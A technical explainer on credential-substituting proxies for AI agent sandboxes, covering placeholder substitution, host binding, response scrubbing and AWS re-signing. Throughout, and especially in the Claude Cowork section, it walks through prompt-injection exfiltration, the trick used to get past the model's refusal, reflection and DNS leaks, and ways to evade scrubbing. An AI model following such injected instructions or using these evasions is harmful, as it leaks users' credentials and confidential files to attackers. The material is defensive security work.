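HTTP Basic authentication sends a username and password in a header. The client joins them with a colon and encodes the result in base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters. Anyone can decode it, because base64 isn't encryption.

Suppose the username is `user`, the placeholder is `PLACEHOLDER` and the real password is `s3cret`. The agent's software encodes `user:PLACEHOLDER` and sends this:

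```
Authorization: Basic dXNlcjpQTEFDRUhPTERFUg==
```

The word PLACEHOLDER no longer appears in the header, so a simple search finds nothing. Searching for `UExBQ0VIT0xERVI=`, which is PLACEHOLDER encoded by itself, fails too. Base64 converts three characters at a time, and the five characters of `user:` shift the placeholder into different groups of three.

Gondolin and Daytona therefore handle this header separately:

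1. The proxy decodes the header's value and gets `user:PLACEHOLDER`.
2. It replaces the placeholder and gets `user:s3cret`.
3. It encodes the result again and sends `Authorization: Basic dXNlcjpzM2NyZXQ=`.

Common tools then work without changes, including curl with its `--user` option. Daytona can also replace a placeholder in the username, because some services expect an API key there. If the operator has already encoded the username and password together, Daytona can store the encoded string as the secret and insert it directly.

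Overwriting avoids the decoding step. Agent Vault takes the real username and password from its vault, encodes them and writes the whole header.

The decoding step works only because base64 is reversible. If the agent's software uses the placeholder to compute a hash or signature, the proxy can't recover the placeholder from the result. The discussion of authentication schemes covers this problem.

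### Replacing a placeholder in a streamed body

Programs often send a large body in pieces, and a proxy can save memory by forwarding each piece as it arrives. But a placeholder can be split between two pieces. Suppose the agent sends `key=PLACEHOLDER&q=cats` and the proxy receives it like this:

```
key=PLACEHO
LDER&q=cats
```

If the proxy searches each piece separately, it finds no placeholder, and the service receives the wrong key. The solution is to hold back the end of each piece until the next one arrives. For a placeholder of length L, the proxy has to hold back L − 1 characters, which is 10 here:

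1. The proxy searches the first piece and finds nothing. It forwards `k` and holds back `ey=PLACEHO`.
2. It adds the second piece, which gives `ey=PLACEHOLDER&q=cats`, and finds the placeholder.
3. It forwards `ey=s3cret` and holds back `&q=cats` in case another placeholder starts there.
4. The body ends, so it forwards the remaining text.

Holding back L − 1 characters is always enough, because if all L characters of the placeholder had arrived, the search would have found it. A proxy with several placeholders sets L to the length of the longest one.

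OpenClaw uses this kind of carry window, so its placeholders also work in large uploads. A proxy can often hold back less text by checking, as KeyClaw does, whether the text ends with something that could be the start of a placeholder. In the example, the proxy could then forward `key=` immediately and hold back only `PLACEHO`.

#### The length header

A request with a body usually has a Content-Length header, which gives the body's length in bytes. The example body has 22 bytes with the placeholder but only 17 with the real password. If the proxy leaves the header at 22, the service waits for five more bytes. It may eventually time out or treat the first five bytes of the next request on the same connection as part of this one. If the secret is longer than the placeholder, the service cuts off the end of the body.

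The proxy sends the headers first, so it needs the new length before it forwards any of the body. It can wait for the whole body, replace the placeholders and then correct the length in the header. Another OpenShell proposal did this for bodies of up to 1 MiB (about a million bytes), a limit meant to keep the proxy from running out of memory.

The proxy can also use chunked encoding, which sends the body in pieces, each preceded by its length, so the request doesn't need a total length. The proxy can then forward pieces as it processes them, but not every service accepts chunked requests.

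A placeholder as long as the real secret would avoid the problem. But it would reveal the secret's length, and the operator would have to change the placeholder whenever a new key had a different length.

microsandbox has automated tests for both formats. One test puts a placeholder between two blocks of 1 MiB each and sends the body with a Content-Length header. The default placeholder, `$MSB_API_KEY`, has 12 characters and the test secret, `real-secret`, has 11, so an uncorrected header would be too high by one. The test passes only if the server receives exactly 2,097,163 bytes, with the secret in the right place. A second test does the same with a chunked body.

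### Requests the proxy can't complete

Some programs compress a request's body to save bandwidth, so the placeholder no longer appears as text, as with base64. A proxy could decompress the body, replace the placeholder and compress it again, but a hostile agent could send a small body that expands to fill the proxy's memory. According to Infisical, its Agent Proxy forwarded compressed bodies and bodies larger than 10 MiB unchanged. The service then receives only the placeholder, so the secret isn't exposed, but the login fails. The operator can usually fix this by turning off compression in the agent's software.

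A proxy also needs a rule for secrets it can't find, for example because the operator misspelled a name. When one header combines several secrets, E2B either fills in all of them or leaves out the whole header, so a service never receives half a login. It also removes any header of the same name that the agent sent. E2B treats a secret containing a line break the same way, because the line break would end the header and turn the rest of the secret into a new header.

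E2B still forwards the request without the header. The service may return an ordinary login error that doesn't identify the proxy as the cause. If the request doesn't require a login, it may succeed, and the mistake can go unnoticed. OpenClaw instead refuses to forward a request if it can't replace a placeholder, which is safer for an agent than an unexplained login failure.

### Logging after substitution

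A log of the agent's requests is safe to share if the proxy writes it before inserting the secrets, because it then contains only placeholders. A log written afterwards contains the real secrets. Gondolin lets operators process each request with their own code, which may run after substitution. It therefore warns them not to log headers or URLs from this code unless they accept that real secrets may end up in the log.

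The order also matters for rules about what the agent may do. In OpenShell, a separate policy component checks each request's path. If the proxy replaces a placeholder in the path before this check, the policy component receives the real token and might log it. If the proxy replaces it after the check, the rules have to allow for paths that contain placeholders. The developers recommended replacing the placeholder first and removing the token from the logs. Checking first seems safer, because the policy component then never handles the token, and a rule can allow for the placeholder by accepting any path that starts with `/bot` and ends with `/sendMessage`.

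Secrets can also leak from the proxy's configuration. When an operator asks Alibaba Cloud for a sandbox's current replacement rules, the response includes the real secrets in plain text. Alibaba Cloud warns operators not to copy this response into general logs or support tickets.

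## Limiting where a secret can go

Destination binding is a rule that a proxy may insert a given secret only into requests to listed hosts. Without this rule, an agent can easily get the real secret. Suppose a poisoned README tells the agent to send `$GITHUB_TOKEN` to attacker.example in an Authorization header. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, but the proxy replaces it with the real token. The attacker's server receives the token and can send it back to the agent.

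### When the operator lists no hosts

Products differ in how they handle a secret that has no list of allowed hosts. Daytona inserts it into requests to any host, although it advises operators to set a list for every secret. An empty list has the same effect in zerobox, another sandboxing tool. OpenClaw never inserts a secret that has no listed host. OpenClaw's default is better because an operator who forgets the list gets a failed login instead of a leak.

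microsandbox lets operators allow every host, but makes it hard to do by accident. In microsandbox's source code, the function for this has "dangerous" in its name and does nothing unless the operator also sets `i_understand_the_risk` to true.

Anthropic's *Credentials* describes two settings for the company's managed agents. With "limited", the operator lists up to 16 hosts that can receive a secret. With "unrestricted", the proxy inserts the secret into requests to any host that the sandbox's network policy permits. The "unrestricted" setting may be acceptable if the policy permits only a single API. If the policy also permits a site where users can post comments, an agent could post the placeholder there. Because the proxy can replace placeholders in request bodies, the published comment could contain the secret itself.

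Giving each secret its own list of allowed hosts avoids this. In an example from Deno, the OpenAI key works only with api.openai.com and the Anthropic key only with api.anthropic.com, so neither company can receive the other's key.

### Secrets and other traffic

Destination binding doesn't restrict requests that contain no secret. An agent with correctly bound keys could still upload a customer's files to an attacker's server. To prevent this, the operator needs a traffic allowlist, which limits the hosts the sandbox can contact.

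Some products let the agent reach any host that a secret can be sent to. Gondolin automatically adds each secret's hosts to the traffic allowlist. OpenClaw also allows traffic to those hosts, but it restricts other traffic only if the operator has set an allowlist. In OpenClaw, an empty allowlist blocks nearly all other traffic, but omitting the setting allows all traffic, so deleting an empty list removes the restriction. In E2B, the rules for inserting secrets don't affect which hosts the sandbox can reach.

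By default, Vercel's sandboxes can reach the whole internet, while Cloudflare's containers have no internet access. fnox blocks requests to any host without a rule, but operators can list extra hosts, such as a package registry, that the agent may contact without a secret.

An allowlist for web requests can miss DNS, the system that translates hostnames into numerical addresses. A program can send data out by putting it in a hostname and looking up that name. For example, looking up `cGFzc3dvcmQ.attacker.example` sends the first part of the name, an encoded "password", to the attacker's DNS server. Vercel warns that a policy with allowed address ranges but no allowed domains leaves DNS lookups unrestricted. By default, Gondolin answers the sandbox's lookups itself with made-up addresses, so programs can't use lookups to send data.

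### A placeholder sent to the wrong host

When the agent sends a placeholder to a host that isn't on the secret's list, the proxy can forward it unchanged, block the request or shut down the sandbox. Daytona forwards it, while Gondolin and OpenClaw block it. microsandbox lets the operator choose, and microsandbox's blog post gives a reason for each choice:

- **Forward:** Monitoring software uploads a record of the agent's session, which happens to contain placeholders. They are harmless there, and blocking the upload would lose the record.
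- **Block:** A prompt injection gets the agent to send its OpenAI key to an unknown domain. Blocking the request keeps even the placeholder's readable name from the attacker.
- **Shut down:** While building a software package, an install script tries to send the operator's npm publishing token to an unknown host. The token is safe, but the script may also have tampered with the package, so the operator can no longer trust anything the sandbox produces.

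A proxy that blocks requests containing a placeholder often needs an exception for the model provider. Otherwise, once the placeholder is in the agent's context, the proxy would cut the agent off from its model. One of microsandbox's tests sets up this exception by letting api.anthropic.com receive the placeholder for a GitHub token.

Blocking is the best default, with exceptions for the model provider and the monitoring service. It also keeps any private data in the same request from being sent, and operators can use a log of blocked requests to detect an attack. In microsandbox 0.5.0, however, adding such an exception replaces the instruction to shut down the sandbox, so an operator can't use both.

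### Wildcards

Operators can often use an asterisk to cover several hosts at once, but `*.example.com` means different things in different products:

| Product | example.com | api.example.com | a.b.example.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vercel | No | Yes | Yes |
| fnox | No | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw | Wildcards not allowed | – | – |

An operator who moves a list from fnox to Daytona could therefore allow more hosts than intended.

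Wildcards are most dangerous on domains where customers can choose their own subdomains, as many web hosting companies allow. If a secret's list includes a wildcard for such a domain, an attacker can open an account, get a matching subdomain and receive the secret. Vercel also allows an asterisk in the middle of a name, so `www.*.com` matches www.example.com but also the website of anyone who registers a .com domain. fnox rejects patterns as broad as `*.com` and recommends wildcards only for domains that the operator controls or fully trusts. Gondolin recommends exact names, which are rarely inconvenient because most APIs use only one or two hosts.

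### Domain fronting

An HTTPS client sends the destination's hostname twice, first unencrypted in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field at the start of the TLS handshake, then in the Host header of the encrypted request. In domain fronting, the client puts an allowed hostname in the SNI field and a different one in the Host header.

This can work because content delivery networks (CDNs) serve many customers' websites from the same machines. A CDN may accept a connection for one customer's site and then use the Host header to deliver the request to another's. Vercel notes that many providers reject requests with mismatched names, but its own firewall doesn't block them by default.

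A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic sees only the first name, so it can't detect the mismatch. Anthropic and Docker both warn that domain fronting may get past their hostname filters. Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic if this is a concern.

A substituting proxy decrypts requests, so it can read the Host header, and it has to check that header as well as the SNI. Suppose a key is bound to api.example.com, and the attacker has a website on the same CDN. The agent opens a connection to api.example.com but puts the attacker's site in the Host header. If the proxy checks only the SNI, it inserts the real key, and the CDN may deliver it to the attacker.

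microsandbox's *TLS interception* describes a check that the names agree, which applies only to domains whose traffic the proxy decrypts. With Vercel, an operator can add a rule that overwrites the Host header with the allowed name. Every rule that inserts a credential should do this, although Vercel's own examples of such rules set only the login header.

### DNS changes and redirects

An allowed hostname can still lead to the wrong machine. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls an allowed hostname changes its address to one inside the operator's network. A common target is 169.254.169.254, where machines hosted by the large cloud companies can request credentials for their own cloud account. The proxy may be able to reach this address even if the sandbox can't.

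Nous Research's Hermes agent uses a proxy that refuses private addresses even if the hostname is on the allowlist. A hostname's address could change between the check and the connection, so Gondolin checks before the request and again when it opens a new connection, and fnox connects only to addresses it has checked. Neither relies on the sandbox for the address. Gondolin looks up the hostname itself, so a hostile program can't influence the check by reporting a false address.

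Blocking private addresses doesn't help if an attacker takes over the DNS records of a real service and points them to a public server. OpenClaw lists this as a limitation because it checks names, not addresses. The attacker would also need a valid certificate for the service's name, but certificate authorities often accept control of a domain's DNS records as proof of ownership.

Redirects, in which a server tells the client to try another address, are easier to handle. If the proxy passes the redirect back to the agent's software, the software sends a new request with the placeholder, and the proxy checks the new host as usual. A proxy that follows redirects itself needs more care because its request already contains the real key. Gondolin follows redirects itself but first checks each new address against the operator's policy.

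### Files that left through an approved host

All of these checks establish that a request is going to the right service, but not whose account it will use there. An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, exploited this gap.

An earlier version of the attack worked against Claude's chat product, which can also run code. Its default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to api.anthropic.com. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger exploited this by hiding instructions in a document that told Claude to save a recent conversation to a file. Claude then uploaded the file to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's API key, so it appeared in the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

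Claude often treated the API key in the instructions as suspicious and refused to follow them. Rehberger got around this by adding harmless code, such as a line that printed "Hello, world". He reported the problem on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged on October 30 that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

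Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, which Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called a "creative workaround". According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, it went like this:

1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential real estate documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file from the internet that claims to be a skill for analysing such documents. It contains hidden instructions in white, 1-point text.
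3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file to api.anthropic.com with the attacker's key. Cowork doesn't ask the user for approval.
5. The attacker opens the file in their own account and asks Claude about it. It contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at resisting prompt injection, but it uploaded customer records in the same way in a separate test.

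Cowork ran the agent's code in a virtual machine and kept the user's credentials outside it. Neither measure helped, because the attacker wanted the files and supplied their own key. The proxy let the request through because the host was approved. Anthropic concluded that it should have thought of the allowlist as a "capability grant", since allowing a host allows everything a caller can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account.

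Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts requests to its API. The proxy accepts only requests with the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine. Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer there. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

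### The agent's own key and somebody else's

Substitution wouldn't have stopped the Cowork attack. The attacker's request contained a real key instead of a placeholder, so a substituting proxy would have had nothing to replace and would have forwarded it. fnox, for instance, forwards a request without a placeholder if it otherwise matches a rule. It logs that it inserted no secret, but by then the files have already been sent.

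A proxy that overwrote both the `x-api-key` and `Authorization` headers would have sent the files to the user's own account. Hermes's proxy checks both headers for Anthropic keys. A proxy that overwrote only one would leave an attacker's key in the other.

Anthropic's approach of rejecting keys from other accounts is better still for services where anyone can open an account. It leaves no unwanted copy of the files in the user's account, and the failed request can alert the operator. A substituting proxy could do the same by requiring every request to a bound host to contain the right placeholder.

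The same problem affects other services that host users' content. Docker warns that an agent could use a broadly allowed domain such as github.com to send out data. Requiring the operator's own key helps only partly, because the agent could use that key to post private files in a public comment.

### Methods and paths

An operator can also limit what the agent does at an approved host. In an example from fnox's manual, a rule restricts a GitHub token to one host, one header, paths that start with `/repos/example/`, and the methods GET, POST and PATCH. The agent can read, create or edit things in the "example" account's repositories, but the proxy refuses a DELETE request. fnox also refuses a request if the placeholder appears outside the named header or more than once, so the agent can't copy the key into a second place.

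Path rules can partly make up for a token that grants too much access. In the 2025 incident where an agent published its user's private repositories, the token covered all of them. A proxy rule that allowed only the public repository's path would have kept the token out of requests for the private ones.

Path rules work less well when a service uses one path for many actions. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, accepts requests to read and to change data at the same address, and they differ only in the request body. A proxy that checks only the method and path can't distinguish them. Path rules also don't control the content of an allowed request, so an agent that is allowed to create comments can put anything in them.

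Vercel's path rules don't block other requests, so an attacker could send a request with their own key to a path that no rule covers, and it would go out unchanged. An operator can prevent this by adding a rule that rejects everything else. This rule has to come last because Vercel applies the first rule that matches.

### Who can change the list

Anyone who can change a secret's list of hosts can usually obtain the secret. Daytona never displays a secret's value after the operator has saved it, but it warns that its `manage:secrets` permission allows this:

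1. An administrator adds a server they control to the secret's list. Daytona doesn't ask for the secret's value.
2. The administrator sends the placeholder to that server from a sandbox that uses the secret.
3. The proxy inserts the real value, and the administrator reads it on the server.

Daytona therefore advises operators to give this permission only to people they would trust with every secret in the organisation. It records the change in its audit log, but the log may only help after the secret has leaked. A safer design would require the administrator to enter the secret again before adding a host, since someone who doesn't know it couldn't add one.

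Someone with a weaker permission, `write:sandboxes`, can attach any of the organisation's secrets to a sandbox, including ones they aren't allowed to view or manage. If the secret has a list of allowed hosts, they can use it only with those hosts. If it has no list, they can obtain it by sending it to their own server.

An operator may give an agent a Daytona API key so it can create sandboxes for its own work. If the key includes `manage:secrets`, a prompt injection could lead the agent to change a list and send out the secret.

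OpenClaw also lets an operator add a host without entering the secret again. When its proxy refuses a request, the error message includes the command that would allow the host. The agent can read this message, and might run the command itself if it has access to OpenClaw's command-line tool, or ask the user to run it. The new host would work from the agent's next run. The operator should therefore deny the agent access to that tool and to OpenClaw's database, and treat an agent's request to add a host as suspiciously as a request for the secret itself.

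## Removing secrets from responses

Destination binding controls where a secret goes, but an approved service may repeat the secret in its response, which exposes it to the agent. This is known as reflection. Some proxies counter it with response scrubbing. They search each response for the real secret and replace it with the placeholder before the agent receives the response.

### Services that repeat what they receive

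When Deno announced its sandbox in February 2026, a commenter on Hacker News described an attack. The agent finds a page on an approved host that takes a name and returns "Hello" followed by that name. The agent enters the placeholder as the name, the proxy replaces it with the real key, and the page returns "Hello" followed by the key.

Others in the discussion gave more realistic examples. A service might repeat the submitted name in an error such as "no such user: foo", and search pages often repeat the search terms. The text can also come back later. An agent could post the placeholder in a public gist, a text snippet on GitHub, and then read the key there. According to fnox, query strings also often end up in a redirect's Location header, which gives the new address.

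A language model can repeat a key too. Suppose an agent prints its OpenAI key variable. The placeholder enters the agent's context, which the harness sends to api.openai.com. If the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, the model receives the real key, because api.openai.com is on the key's list of allowed hosts. The user or an attacker can then ask the model for it.

All these attacks need a proxy that replaces placeholders outside the headers. Participants concluded that Deno's proxy changed only headers, which services are much less likely to repeat. Docker has since narrowed its proxy too. In August 2026, it replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request, but by December it did so only in selected headers. Reflection is still possible, because debugging pages and some error messages also repeat headers.

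### OpenAI's test with httpbin

httpbin.org is a public testing site, and its /headers page returns the headers of whatever request it receives. OpenAI's *Shell*, the manual for a tool that runs a model's commands in a container, uses this page to demonstrate placeholders. The developer binds a test secret, `debug-secret-123`, to httpbin.org under the name API_KEY. The prompt then asks the model to call the page with the header `Authorization: Bearer $API_KEY` and report what it sees.

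If the substitution works, httpbin receives the real value and returns something like this:

```
{"headers": {
  "Authorization": "Bearer debug-secret-123",
  "Host": "httpbin.org"
}}
```

The manual doesn't include the model's answer. OpenAI promises that raw secrets "don't appear in model-visible context", but keeping that promise here would require a filter on the response. The manual describes only a sidecar that inserts secrets into requests to approved hosts. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), OpenAI's engineering account of the system, explains that each command's output goes into the model's next prompt, and it doesn't mention a filter either. Unless OpenAI has an undocumented filter, the model sees `debug-secret-123`.

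By November 2026, OpenAI had a Java version of the example that avoids the problem. It calls a page that returns only a status code, discards the response body, and tells the model never to print request headers or secrets. The Python and JavaScript versions still used the /headers page. The Java version is the better one to copy when using a real key, although a prompt injection could override its instruction to the model.

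### Searching the response

Scrubbing reverses the substitution:

1. The proxy remembers which secrets it inserted into the request.
2. It searches the response's headers and body for their real values.
3. It replaces each match with the agent's placeholder.
4. It forwards the changed response.

The source code of wardn, a small credential proxy, includes a test in which a service returns the error message `Invalid key: sk-proj-real-key-123`. The agent receives the message with its own placeholder in place of the key. wardn searches for longer secrets first, in case one secret contains another.

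wardn looks only for secrets it inserted into that particular request. In another test, a response contains two secrets from the vault, and wardn leaves the one it didn't insert. This could be a problem with stored text. If such a proxy also replaced placeholders in bodies, an agent could save a key in a public gist and then read the gist without logging in. The second request would contain no placeholder, so the proxy wouldn't look for the key. Searching every response for every secret available to the sandbox would close this gap, at the cost of more work and more accidental matches.

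Daytona makes the strongest promise, that the sandbox's code can "never read the plaintext" even if a service repeats the secret. When developers test their setup with an echo service, the response therefore always shows the placeholder, so a working substitution looks like a failure. Daytona recommends calling the real service and checking the status code instead.

In August 2026, Novita promised only that its proxy "attempts" to restore the placeholder in responses that match a secret and use a supported format. The company doesn't list those formats. This weaker promise is more realistic, because searching for known text can't catch every form of a secret.

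Some products don't scrub responses at all. Gondolin lists response content among the things its proxy doesn't change, and OpenClaw warns that a service that repeats credentials in its responses can return the real value to the agent. According to the December 2026 version of its manual, Docker filters a response only if the proxy inserted a custom secret into the request. It doesn't filter responses to requests that use an ordinary stored key, such as the operator's GitHub token.

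### Where matching fails

A scrubber searches for particular bytes, so a service can hide a secret from it just by writing the secret differently. Permit's *Security*, the security manual for another egress proxy, lists the forms that Permit's scrubber recognises, as does Docker's manual. Varlock searches only for the exact value. For the made-up secret `blue/river42`, they compare like this:

| Form in the response | Example | Docker | Permit | Varlock |
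|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | `blue/river42` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Percent-encoded | `blue%2Friver42` | Yes | Only if inserted in the query string | No |
| JSON escape | `blue\u002friver42` | Yes | No | No |
| Base64 | `Ymx1ZS9yaXZlcjQy` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hexadecimal | `626c75652f72697665723432` | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | `BLUE/RIVER42` | No | No | No |
| Two separate fields | `blue/r` and `iver42` | No | No | No |

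Even the "yes" for base64 may not cover every case. A secret's encoding depends on the text before it, as in HTTP Basic authentication, so searching for the base64 form of the secret alone can miss it inside a longer encoded string.

An attacker can get a secret past the scrubber in any form the scrubber doesn't recognise. A language model is especially useful for this because it can spell a key backwards or give half of it at a time. Varlock calls its scrubbing "defense-in-depth, not a boundary" and tells operators to assume that an agent can recover a secret from any host that reflects it.

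#### Compressed and partial responses

Compression hides a secret in any of these forms, and Varlock passes compressed responses to the agent without scrubbing them. A hostile agent can therefore bypass scrubbing by requesting compression in the Accept-Encoding header, if the service supports it. A proxy could prevent this by removing the header, as long as the service then sends uncompressed responses.

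HTTP also lets a client request part of a file. If a secret occupies bytes 100 to 111, an agent can request the bytes up to 105 and then the rest, so neither response contains the whole secret. Varlock doesn't scrub partial responses, because a change in length would contradict the byte range given in the response's headers. It also skips response bodies larger than 2 MB.

Docker returns a 502 error for partial responses and for compression methods it doesn't support. This is safer, but it can break legitimate downloads. Permit is stricter and withholds any response that is compressed or doesn't use chunked encoding. Many ordinary responses have a fixed length instead of chunks, so an operator might have to turn off scrubbing for a credential to make a service work. With scrubbing off, Permit returns any reflected secret to the agent.

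#### Streams and character sets

A secret in a streamed response can be split between two pieces. The proxy can catch a split secret by holding back the end of each piece, as it does when replacing placeholders in requests. fnox scrubs responses of any size as they arrive. This also works with server-sent events, a format that AI services use to deliver an answer a few words at a time.

But holding back text doesn't help if the service puts each part of the secret in a separate event:

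```
data: {"text": "blue/r"}

data: {"text": "iver42"}
```

The agent's software joins the two values, but other characters separate them in the response the proxy scans. To find the secret, the proxy would have to parse the service's format and join the values itself. Docker's filter also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

Character sets cause similar problems. Varlock can't find a secret in UTF-16, which normally uses two bytes for each letter. wardn scrubs a body only if it is valid UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, so a single invalid byte anywhere in the response can let a secret through.

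### Guessing a secret

Even a scrubber that catches every copy of a secret can reveal it. Suppose an approved service returns the text it receives unchanged. An agent could send it a list of possible passwords, along with the placeholder so that the proxy checks the response for the real password. If the response has the placeholder where the agent wrote `sunshine`, then `sunshine` is the password.

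This is an argument from how scrubbing works, not a reported attack. If the service returns up to a million characters per response and the agent sends ten requests a second, the agent can try about 1.1 million eight-character passwords a second, since each guess and its separator take nine characters. It can try fewer if the guesses are longer.

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
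|---|---|---|
| A password from a list of common ones | 10 million | 9 seconds |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 26⁸, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 days |
| Forty random letters and digits | 62⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10⁷¹ | About 6 × 10⁵⁸ years |

The attack won't work against a long random API key. The agent can't guess the key one character at a time either, because the scrubber matches only the complete value. Short passwords are at risk, and a service's limit on failed logins may not protect them, because the agent doesn't log in with its guesses.

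Withholding the whole response would reveal less than rewriting it, because the agent would learn only that one of about 111,000 guesses was right. But the agent could then halve the list with each new request and find the password in 17 more requests. The proxy would have to end the session at the first match to prevent this.

Very short strings such as `abc` often appear in responses by chance, so wardn doesn't scrub secrets of eight characters or fewer. If a service includes such a secret in its response, the agent can read it without guessing. Docker refuses to insert custom secrets shorter than eight characters, which is better because those secrets never leave the proxy.

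### Credentials the proxy has never seen

Scrubbing can't find a credential that a service has just created. Suppose an agent logs in to a website with placeholders for a username and password. The proxy inserts the real values, and the site returns a session cookie, a string that the agent's software sends with later requests to stay logged in. The proxy has no record of the cookie's value, so it passes the cookie on, and the agent now has a real bearer credential. The same can happen with an access token from an OAuth login, or with a new API key if the agent has permission to create one.

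A proxy can deal with this by capturing the new credential. Docker does so for OAuth:

1. The kit, Docker's configuration package, names the address that issues tokens and the hosts that accept them.
2. When a response from that address contains tokens, the proxy keeps them and gives the sandbox placeholders instead.
3. Docker can write the placeholders into a credential file, where the agent's software expects to find its login.
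4. The proxy inserts the real token into later requests to the listed hosts.

The proxy has to know where to find the tokens in a response. In December 2026, Docker supported only providers that return a field named `refresh_token`, which holds the token a client uses to get new access tokens. It also rejected unencrypted token exchanges. A kit can turn off capture with the `passthrough` setting, which lets the real tokens enter the sandbox. As of August 2026, capture didn't work for third-party agents, so logging in from inside the sandbox left the real token there.

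Docker documents this only for OAuth tokens, not for session cookies. In principle, a proxy could handle cookies in much the same way, by storing each value from the Set-Cookie header, giving the agent a placeholder, and restoring the real value in later requests. But a website can set new cookies in any response, and many of them only store preferences. A proxy that can't tell which cookies are credentials would have to capture them all, which could break pages whose scripts read a cookie's value.

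Keeping the login out of the sandbox altogether is simpler. nono-proxy, nono's proxy component, can exchange a client ID and secret for an access token itself, and it gets a new token when the old one has less than 30 seconds left. fnox can also obtain short-lived credentials itself, and it usually replaces them five minutes before they expire. After replacing a credential, it keeps scrubbing the old value from responses in case a service returns it late.

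## Authentication schemes that defeat substitution

Replacing a placeholder works only if the agent's software puts the secret into the request, either unchanged or in a form the proxy can decode, as in HTTP Basic authentication. For many services, the client instead uses the secret to calculate something, such as a signature, and sends only the result. If the client calculates with a placeholder, the result is wrong and doesn't contain the placeholder, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

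Databases, SSH servers and mail servers are also difficult because they don't use HTTP. OAuth tokens are sent in HTTP requests, but they expire, and a person often has to approve the first one. A proxy can handle most of these cases by logging in itself instead of editing the agent's login attempt.

### AWS Signature Version 4

Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues an access key ID together with a secret access key. The client sends the ID openly, like a username. It never sends the secret access key, and uses it only to sign requests with HMAC-SHA256, a function that takes a key and a message and returns 64 hexadecimal digits. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key.

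AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* includes a test case with a made-up secret, `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY`. The client wants the first ten bytes of a file in S3, the AWS storage service:

```
GET /test.txt HTTP/1.1
Host: examplebucket.s3.amazonaws.com
Range: bytes=0-9
x-amz-date: 20130524T000000Z
x-amz-content-sha256: <hash of the empty body>
```

It signs the request like this:

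1. The client rewrites the request in a standard form, with lower-case header names in alphabetical order and the hash of the body at the end. It hashes this text and gets a value that starts with 7344ae5b.
2. It puts together a "string to sign" from the name of the algorithm, the time, the scope `20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request` and the hash from the first step.
3. It derives a signing key from the secret in four rounds of HMAC, then uses that key to sign the string:

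```
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20130524")
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, "us-east-1")
ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, "s3")
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")
Signature  = HMAC(SigningKey, string to sign)
```

4. The signature starts with f0e8bdb8. The client sends it in the Authorization header, along with the access key ID, the scope and a list of the headers it signed.

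AWS has the same secret, so it repeats the calculation and denies the request if the signatures differ. If an attacker changed `bytes=0-9` to `bytes=0-99`, the hash in the first step would change, so the signatures would no longer match. AWS also denies most requests that arrive more than five minutes from their timestamp. Someone who copies a signed request can therefore repeat only that request, within a few minutes.

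The four rounds limit the signing key to one date, region and service. AWS suggests giving servers this key instead of the secret, and an operator could in principle do the same for an agent. But the key works for up to seven days, and whoever holds it can sign any S3 request in that region. AWS's client software also expects the original pair of keys.

### A signature made with a placeholder

Suppose the sandbox has placeholders for both AWS keys. The client starts the chain with "AWS4" and the placeholder, so every later value is different. The agent's request then contains this header:

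```
Authorization: AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
  Credential=PLACEHOLDER_ID/<scope>,
  SignedHeaders=<names of the signed headers>,
  Signature=<64 digits calculated from the placeholder>
```

A substituting proxy can replace `PLACEHOLDER_ID`, because the ID travels as plain text. But AWS then receives a real ID with a signature made with the placeholder secret, and denies the request. To succeed, the proxy must calculate a new signature with the real secret.

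Signing also interferes with other replacements. If the proxy replaces a placeholder in the body after the client has signed it, the body no longer matches its hash.

### Proxies that sign again

A proxy that has decrypted the request has everything it needs for a new signature except the secret, which it can get from the vault. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes how the OpenShell sandbox does this:

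1. The operator stores the real keys outside the sandbox and sets the sandbox's AWS variables to the word `placeholder`.
2. The agent's AWS client signs a request with the placeholder, as usual.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and removes the Authorization header.
4. It signs the request with the real keys and forwards it.

Request signing protects the secret better than substitution can. The service never receives the secret, so it can't repeat it in a response. If a request goes to the wrong host, that host gets only a signature for a request addressed to itself.

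Products differ in how the proxy learns the region and service. In OpenShell, the operator names the service, and the proxy usually reads the region from the hostname. The proxies described in Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* and iron-proxy's *Changelog* read both from the scope in the agent's signature. A single rule can then cover every AWS service, but the agent chooses which service to use. Both products allow every region and service unless the operator lists the permitted ones. An operator who wants the agent to use only Bedrock, the AWS service for language models, should list it. Otherwise, the proxy would also sign a request to delete files from S3.

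Varlock reads the scope from the agent's signature, so it blocks unsigned requests. *AWS SigV4 Proxy*, an open-source tool for programs in general, accepts unsigned requests and signs them, so a simple script can use it without a placeholder.

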